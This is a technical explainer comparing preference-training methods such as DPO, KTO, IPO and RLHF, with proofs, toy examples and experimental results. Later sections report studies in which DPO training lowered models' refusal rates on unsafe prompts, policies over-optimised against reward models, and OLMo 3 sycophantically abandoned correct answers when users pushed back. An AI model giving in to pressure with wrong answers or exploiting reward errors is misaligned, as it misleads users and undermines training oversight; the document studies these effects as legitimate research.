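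### KTO's own theoretical results

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer three results to explain how KTO can compete with DPO despite learning from a weaker signal. They revised the proofs in the paper's current version.

According to Proposition 4.1, an example has almost no effect on KTO training when its log-ratio is very far from the reference point in either direction, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. KTO weights each example's gradient in proportion to s(1 − s), so a desirable response with β(r − z₀) at −3 gets only 18% of the maximum weight. DPO, by contrast, gives nearly full weight to a comparison in which the chosen response's β-scaled log-ratio is 3 below the rejected one's.

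This helps if the label is wrong, as the response may be far behind because it is bad. But it may also be a good response that is hard for the model to learn, and KTO cannot distinguish the two cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

By Theorem 4.2, maximising the likelihood of preferences doesn't determine how much people value the responses. For example, suppose the responses "cat", "hamster" and "horse" have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference point and β are both 1. Their logistic values are then 0.50, 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all preferences and the best policy unchanged, but if the reference point stays at 1, all three values rise to almost 1.

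The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the reference point stays fixed. If the reference point were the average reward, it would also rise by 10 and the values wouldn't change. The theorem also doesn't mean that KTO can use the missing information, because KTO calculates its values from the policy's log-ratios, and two identical policies have identical log-ratios.

Theorem 4.3 is about contradictory labels. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, and a majority p of labellers prefer A while the rest prefer B. The best DPO policy gives B more often than A if

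p^(1/β) · π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(B)

A KTO update with equal weights, by contrast, always raises the probability of A relative to B.

For example, if p is 60%, β is 1 and the reference model gives A 20% of the time, the best DPO policy gives A 27% of the time and B, the minority's choice, 73% of the time. RLHF also favours the minority's choice here, as it did with "cat" and "hamster" when β was 3. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels scores A 0.41 higher than B, and the best policy for that reward also gives A 27% of the time.

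The theorem also compares two different things, DPO's end point and the direction of KTO's next step. DPO raises the probability of A too, but stops at 27%, up from 20%. Further KTO updates keep moving it towards 100%, and would do so even with a majority of 51%. With β at 0.1, a more usual setting, the best DPO policy gives A 94% of the time, and B stays ahead only if the reference model favours it by more than 58 to 1.

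Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but the theorem covers disagreement over a single pair, not cycles among three or more responses. They also acknowledge that always favouring the majority's preference conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Attempts to unify the methods

*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single framework for RLHF, DPO and KTO. A developer gives each response an explicit score, either a binary label or a rating, from a person, a reward model or another language model. The developer then trains the policy until its implicit reward matches that score, which turns reinforcement learning into regression.

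The partition function, Z(x), is a problem for regression on single responses. DPO cancels it by subtracting one response's reward from another's, but a single response has only one reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes UNA as eliminating Z(x), but the general derivation by Wang and colleagues leads back to DPO's formula, which still contains the term β log Z(x), and they remove that term by assuming it is zero.

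In the pet example, this assumption leads to a different policy from the best RLHF policy. With β at 1, implicit rewards of exactly 1, 2 and 0 would require probabilities that sum to 3.78, but a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. A least-squares fit that counts the three responses equally gives 39% for "cat", 48% for "hamster" and 13% for "horse", whereas the best RLHF policy gives 36%, 59% and 5%. Subtracting 1.33 from each reward before fitting would make the two policies match, but 1.33 is log Z(x), which developers can't compute for a real model. Wang and colleagues put implicit and explicit rewards on a common scale before training, but that doesn't guarantee the right shift for each prompt.

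*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the log-ratio can become very large and make the regression unstable if the reference model gives a good response almost no probability.

UNA includes DPO's loss unchanged for comparisons, but it doesn't include KTO's loss. For binary labels, it sets the target to 1 or 0 and uses log-loss or squared error, so its replacement for KTO is close to the classifier of Jung and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that this version outperforms KTO, but their results are mixed. It scored higher than KTO on all seven benchmarks with Mistral 7B as the starting model, but lower on five of the seven with Llama 8B and with Qwen 8B.

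## When do DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model?

The proof that DPO and RLHF share a best policy assumes ideal preferences, data and networks, and real training meets none of these assumptions. Some of these failures lead both methods to the same wrong policy, so only the others can explain why a DPO model would differ from an RLHF model trained on the same comparisons.

### Preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model

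Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if the Bradley-Terry assumption used in the derivation fails and no set of rewards fits the preferences, provided that the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. Both methods fit the same formula to the same comparisons, so they have the same best fit even when that fit is imperfect.

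In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer "hamster" to "cat", 73% prefer "cat" to "horse" and 73% prefer "hamster" to "horse", and no set of rewards fits all three rates exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards put "hamster" 0.68 above "cat" and "cat" 0.68 above "horse". These rewards predict rates of 66% for the first two pairs and 80% for "hamster" over "horse". A reward model learns those gaps, and DPO's implicit rewards end up with the same ones.

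### Near-certain preferences and few labels

The condition about a finite minimum fails more often than one might expect. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The best policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

Having too few labels causes the same problem even where people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. With only one label per pair, every preference in the dataset looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated this with three responses and one label for each pair, with labels that formed a consistent ranking. The model trained with DPO always gave the top-ranked response, at every penalty strength they tried.

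Unlike the model in the simulation, a language model shares parameters between prompts, so fitting the label on one pair can make it harder to fit a conflicting label on a similar pair. This gives it some protection against overfitting, but a large network trained for enough passes over the data can still fit nearly every label.

RLHF can have the same problem, because its reward model minimises the same loss. With one label per pair and no regularisation, the gap between the reward model's scores also grows without limit, and the policy that maximises those scores is just as extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the score gap on a unanimous pair stops at 3 and β is 1, a policy that starts at 50% for each response ends at 95% for A instead of 100%. DPO developers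 can also limit the effect by stopping training early. RLHF therefore has this advantage only when developers regularise the reward model.

The same paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous pair can't overwhelm the KL penalty. Its loss on a comparison is

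L = ( log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's loss on a single comparison always falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β) and rises equally for gaps the same distance above or below that target. The table shows the best policies when everybody prefers A to B and the reference model produces each half the time.

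| β | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

IPO limits overfitting, but it doesn't reproduce RLHF. In the original pet example with β at 1, RLHF and DPO give "cat" 36% of the time, "hamster" 59% and "horse" 5%. If the comparisons are between samples from the reference model, ideal IPO gives "cat" 48%, "hamster" 36% and "horse" 16%. IPO moves less from the reference model because "hamster" beats a typical reference response 69% of the time and "cat" 48%, a difference of only 0.21, whereas their rewards differ by 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses.

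### Responses missing from the comparisons

DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its loss includes only responses that appear in the comparisons. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem by assuming that the compared responses come from the reference model and measuring coverage by the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). If a policy gives some response 30% of the time and the reference model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 300. A high ratio means the policy gives a response much more often than it appears in the data.

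Suppose the reference model answers "tarantula" once in a million times, and no comparison includes that answer. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratios among "cat", "hamster" and "horse". A policy that gives these answers 36%, 59% and 5% of the time has the same loss as one that gives them 3.6%, 5.9% and 0.5% of the time and answers "tarantula" the other 90%.

The RLHF objective clearly distinguishes these two policies because its KL penalty averages over each policy's own responses. With β at 1, the tarantula policy has a penalty of about 12, far more than any available reward could offset. Even if the reward model wrongly gave "tarantula" the top score of 2, the probability of that response under the best RLHF policy would rise only from one in a million to about two in a million.

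Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio must stay bounded for every policy the network could express, whereas RLHF needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF's best policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model does, so its KL penalty can't exceed the reward it gains. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO has no equivalent limit because nothing bounds its implicit reward.

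Global coverage is very hard to meet. With 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−500 or less. A policy that always gave that response would be at least 10^500 times as likely to give it as the reference model. The bound on DPO's error grows in proportion to this ratio, so it is useless for an unrestricted policy. The guarantee for RLHF is never worse, but it can also be weak. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which still allows a policy to always give a response that the reference model gives about once in 500 million times.

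The theorem depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. If the reward model can give an unseen response an unlimited score, RLHF fails in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider unlimited scores unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that DPO's loss permits a policy that favours bad responses outside the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO may never produce such a policy, because training starts from the reference model and changes the probability of unseen responses only through parameters they share with seen ones. These shared parameters can even help. Song and colleagues describe a case where DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response although the dataset doesn't contain it.

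Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that DPO's missing KL penalty matters in practice. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
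|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The gain was smaller on general chat with Llama 3 8B, where HyPO's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that published PPO results on the summarisation task are better than HyPO's. HyPO also has to generate text during training, so it saves less computation than DPO does.

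### Networks that can't represent the answer

The reward model may be unable to represent people's true reward, and the policy network may be unable to represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues work out whether DPO or RLHF does better when one, both or neither of these limits applies. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so that these limits are the only source of error, and they judge each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

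| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | A tie if the two networks can express the same rewards; otherwise either method can do better |

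A small example shows how a limited policy hurts DPO. Responses 1 and 2 both have a reward of 1, and response 3 has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable number, t, and gives the three responses with probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Raising t favours response 1, and lowering it favours response 2. Moving t far from 0 in either direction makes the bad response rare, but it also makes one of the good responses rare.

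With β at 0.1, RLHF changes t despite that drawback, and its objective rises from 0.67 to 0.89. DPO leaves t at zero, because comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push it up by the same amount that comparisons between responses 2 and 3 push it down.

Now suppose that the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between the other two. The best fit to the comparisons gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model unchanged. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so this restriction doesn't affect it and it learns to avoid response 3.

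If the reward model and the policy have the same limitation, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can do better than either because it collects comparisons on the current policy's responses, and so fits the reward where accuracy matters most. It doesn't overcome DPO's disadvantage when only the policy is limited.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when the reward model was weak, with or without a weak policy. The runs used online DPO, so they provide little evidence about the standard offline form, and GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

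### How DPO can lower the reward

Gopalan and colleagues use the same one-parameter policy but give responses 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 2, 3 and 1. They show that training with DPO can make the policy worse than it was at the start. Their argument holds for any sufficiently large β, and this example uses β = 5 to keep the numbers simple.

The implicit rewards of the three responses are 5t, −5t and 0, up to a shared constant. The reward for response 3 is therefore always halfway between the other two, and no value of t can match the true rewards. DPO instead finds the value of t that best fits the comparisons, with more frequent pairs given more weight.

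Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets 5t = 1, which gives t = 0.2. This makes response 1 more common, but it also makes response 2, the best of the three, rarer.

| Policy | t | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 1.94 |
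| DPO, equal numbers for each pair | −0.09 | 31% | 36% | 33% | 2.03 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 2 | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 2.03 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | −0.11 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 2.04 |

An RLHF reward model doesn't depend on t. With enough data, it can learn the rewards 2, 3 and 1 even if comparisons involving response 2 are rare, because every pair still appears many times. The policy stage then lowers t to the value that gives the best average reward after the penalty. With a finite dataset, the reward model might also get the reward for response 2 wrong.

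The example satisfies every other condition for equivalence. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO reaches the exact minimum of its loss, and the coverage ratio never exceeds 3 because the reference model gives every response a third of the time. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' proof that it is sufficient, because their proof also assumes that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true reward on the covered responses, and the policy in the example can't meet that assumption.

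It is hard to judge how much the example matters for a real language model. The example needs a one-parameter policy and a very lopsided dataset, and DPO almost matches RLHF once the pairs are balanced. A model with billions of parameters has far more freedom to fit the comparisons, but it also has vastly more responses to fit.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. It allows only corrections that would not move the policy under RLHF. Here, for example, adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 favours neither, so t does not change. With corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, and t at −0.1, the corrected rewards are −0.5 + 2.5, 0.5 + 2.5 and 0 + 1, which are exactly 2, 3 and 1. AuxDPO can therefore fit all the comparisons at almost the same t as RLHF, whichever pairs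 are most common.

The main test of AuxDPO used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI feedback, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The model scored 25% before this training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The test didn't include an RLHF model, so the gain doesn't show that AuxDPO came any closer to the RLHF solution.

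### Why two stages can help

RLHF trains a reward model only on the comparisons, and the policy learns people's preferences only through that model. This extra step adds no information about those preferences and may lose some, so it may seem odd that RLHF could ever do better than DPO.

Swamy and colleagues explain RLHF's possible advantage over DPO by a gap between generation and verification, meaning that recognising a good response is often easier than producing one. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, a reward model can find it with limited data. The reinforcement learning stage then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies open to DPO.

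Shi and colleagues show why the policy's task can be harder than the reward model's, even if the two networks are the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but the policy chooses one token at a time, so DPO must also teach it how each early token affects the chance of a good response.

Suppose a good ending has a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, with β at 1. The reference model reaches a good ending 90% of the time after opening with "Sure", but only 10% of the time after "Well". The reward depends only on the ending, but an optimal policy must also reflect the value of each opening, which is log(0.9e + 0.1), or 0.93, for "Sure" and log(0.1e + 0.9), or 0.16, for "Well". These values depend on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, and a long response requires one at every token. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO needs many more comparisons uses a task that exploits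 this difference between the reward and the values.

According to Shi and colleagues, experiments by Swamy and colleagues support the explanation, including a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which online DPO improved little on standard DPO. But the explanation applies only where the reward is simpler than the policy. If the reward is just as complicated, or the reward model is too small to learn it, the first stage loses information that the second can't recover. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

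### Must the best policy favour the chosen response?

Yang and colleagues turn their objection, that DPO needs the best RLHF policy to favour the preferred response, into a formal theorem. Theorem 3.5 holds that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this is true of every comparison in the dataset, which requires

log(π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) > −(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) / β

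The condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the worse response. Suppose it gives the better response 5% of the time and the worse one 95%, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The left side is then −2.9, which is less than the −1 on the right.

RLHF's best policy multiplies the odds of the better response (0.05/0.95) by e, which raises its probability from 5% to 12.5%. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which gives the same 12.5%. The two methods agree even though the condition fails, as in the pet example with β at 3, so the "only if" half of the theorem is wrong.

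The error is in the second half of the proof. Yang and colleagues take the best RLHF policy, shift it slightly towards the better response, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the 73% of comparisons that the better response won and leave out the other 27%, whose effect cancels that of the 73% at the RLHF optimum. This step also never uses the assumption that the theorem's condition fails, so if it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ even in the cases where the theorem says they agree.

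In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's substitution is valid whether or not the condition holds. They instead base the claim on DPO pushing the gap between the two responses towards infinity. DPO does this if all the labels on a pair agree, but it does so with any reference model, and an unregularised reward model has the same problem.

The criticism of the RLHF objective still stands, and so does a practical warning about finite training. A falling DPO loss doesn't show that a model has come to favour the responses people prefer, because the loss falls throughout the range from 5% to 12.5% while the policy still favours the worse response.

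Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5% of the comparisons in one dataset, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and β at 0.1. This figure probably overstates the problem, because in many of the failing pairs the chosen response may simply be longer. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer response usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one, whatever its quality. The log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 47 in this dataset, which is far too large for a typical difference in reward to offset.

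They also tested the effect of a bad reference model directly, by first fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO on the remaining data then reached a length-corrected win rate of 17% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28% for their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin by which the chosen response must win. With an ordinary reference model, the difference was much smaller, at 25% for DPO and 27% for CPO, although a different judge scored those runs. The results suggest that DPO works poorly from a bad starting point, but without an RLHF run they don't show whether RLHF would have done any better.

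## What does DPO do to a model's behaviour during training?

DPO can make a model less likely to give the responses that labellers chose, even while the loss falls. Researchers have also found that the implicit reward is inaccurate on unfamiliar wording, that models often get worse if training changes them too much, and that a DPO stage can make a model abandon correct answers under pressure. Reinforcement learning has related problems, though the causes sometimes differ.

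### Why chosen responses can lose probability

Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 60% of the time and "Never" 30% of the time, and labellers prefer "No". The table shows two policies that training could reach with β = 0.1.

| Policy | No | Never | Yes | Other | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.69 |
| Probability moves to "No" | 89.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 5% | 0.52 |
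| Probability moves to "Yes" | 30% | 0.3% | 64.7% | 5% | 0.52 |

Both trained policies have the same loss because both give "No" 100 times as often as "Never", up from twice as often before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and "Yes" doesn't appear in it.

DPO can lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the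 probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place.

Their explanation starts from the vectors that a model uses to represent words. Suppose that each vector has two numbers, for how negative and how conversational a word is: (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Multiplying this direction by each word's vector gives the change in the word's score: −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. The negativity that "No" and "Never" share mostly cancels in the subtraction, so the direction that remains need not point towards "No". (Training also adjusts the word vectors, which this example ignores.)

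For longer responses, the theory leads to a similarity score called CHES. The score is a·b − a·a, where a and b are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the effect.

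### What displacement did to refusals

The same paper tested whether displacement could undo safety training. The researchers sampled two responses from the model for each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and another model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, like "No" and "Never".

DPO on these comparisons cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training's only goal was refusal. Refusals fell similarly on held-out prompts. These results don't show that DPO usually has this effect. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign there. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses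 are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This still worked with 15% of the comparisons but not with more, so it means discarding most of the labels. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen responses also raised the refusal rate, but by less. Training on more varied responses, drawn from many models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

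Later work changes the loss to reduce displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a regularisation term that keeps the probability of chosen responses roughly steady under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty. If t is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, the paper proves that preventing displacement requires a penalty function whose minimum is not below t = 1. KL fails this condition because it uses t log t, whose minimum is at about t = 0.37. The condition is not known to be sufficient. The replacement penalty reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main tests used only one model and one dataset.

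Reinforcement learning can also fail to make good responses more likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that the probability of correct answers often barely rises under GRPO, and sometimes falls. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this probability rose more on average when GRPO ignored incorrect answers. Because incorrect answers may still help exploration, the author favours reducing the influence of only the harmful tokens within them. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the problem to the collapse of training in models that use tools.

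*SPS* (2026) describes another effect of negative updates in reinforcement learning. Lowering the probability of an already improbable response raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable response gains probability while nearly all the others lose it. These GRPO results concern tasks with correct answers, and don't show how large the problem is in RLHF with a reward model. Online training can at least evaluate new behaviours as they appear, which standard DPO can't do.

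### How well the implicit reward judges unfamiliar responses

A model trained with DPO can also be used to judge which of two responses is better, by comparing their implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well such a model would generalise compared with one trained using an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models and explicit reward models on the same comparisons, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out data from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

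The previous section gave one possible explanation, that recognising a good response is easier than producing one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that this doesn't account for the gap in judging. They trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Used as an implicit reward model, it identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, even though it couldn't generate a single valid route. The explanation may still apply to the quality of responses from DPO and RLHF models, which this experiment didn't compare.

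Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal state after it processes a response, and responses with similar meanings tend to produce similar states. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities for particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one.

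In a simple test, researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly. Implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance, which means training had reversed the preference for the new wording.

The results on ordinary data were more mixed. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback.

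| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, so it is not less accurate on every kind of unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage to future work.

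Developers can avoid the weakness by using an explicit reward model to judge new responses between rounds of DPO. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2B, which had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 after one round of DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with an explicit reward model as the judge, and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. RLHF already uses an explicit reward model, but the table shows that such a model is also less accurate on data unlike its training data, and reinforcement learning can exploit its errors.

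### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means that a policy's reward-model score keeps rising after its responses have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to study this. The gold model labelled the training data for a second reward model, and the researchers measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model.

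DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that too much optimisation can still make its results worse, as it does in reinforcement learning. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. They tried seven values of β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak, models often did best after only a quarter of the data. The formula d(a − b log d), which Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, also fitted these win rates well. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants.

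The cause is different, however. DPO's loss permits policies that favour responses missing from the dataset, as in the "tarantula" example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on a small artificial task with one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside that comparison.

In their language-model experiments, win rates improved at first while the chosen responses were losing probability, and declined only later, which helps to distinguish over-optimisation from displacement. Some loss of probability is expected if the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is the negative of a KL divergence, so it must fall below zero as soon as the policy changes.

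A larger β, a larger model or earlier stopping reduces over-optimisation. IPO was less prone to it than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. A penalty on length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. It is difficult to choose when to stop because neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy was closely related to the win rate, so developers need to judge the model's responses during training.

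### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Training can also change behaviour that the comparisons don't appear to cover. Blank, Ying and colleagues examined OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). The model's developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

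The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of answers that the model changed from right to wrong. The researchers also trained new versions from the supervised model to find out which data and methods raised this rate.

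| Training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% |
| Official model after DPO | 31.6% |
| Official model after reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B (chosen) against Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 38.1% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| KTO on the DPO data | 33.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

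Most of the rise came from the half of the data built with a technique called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen response and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected one. Hardly any of the data resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none with a sycophantic response. In pairs where only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

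Blank and colleagues propose that when one teacher model, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one, DPO teaches the difference between them. The reward that best explains the labels is then log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities of response y under C and R. DPO therefore rewards anything that C does more often than R, whether or not it is good. For example, Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%, a log-ratio of about 3.1. Across 15 pairs of teachers, this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

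Results are mixed on whether the teachers' sycophancy matters separately from their general ability. The larger OLMo 2 model is less sycophantic, and using it for the chosen responses gave a rate of 11.9%, against 17.9% with the roles reversed, which supports the proposal. But Qwen3 14B is also slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, and using the 14B model for the chosen responses doubled the rate to 24.5%. Some other difference between the teachers must also matter, and the formula doesn't explain how ordinary responses convey a tendency to give in.

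Filtering out the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, and 75,000 randomly selected delta-learning pairs were enough to reproduce the official DPO model's sycophancy rate. Blank and colleagues instead recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. Tülu 3 8B used such a pool, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When the researchers replaced the pool's responses with those of the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. A large pool doesn't always prevent an increase, since OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs also made the model more sycophantic.

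The effect depends on how the user objects. When the user named a particular wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The study covers only two model families, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and one kind of sycophancy. Preference training can also improve related behaviour. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 7B put warmth ahead of the user's goal on one group of advice questions. Supervised fine-tuning made no difference to this failure rate, but DPO then cut it from 52.3% to 13.8%.

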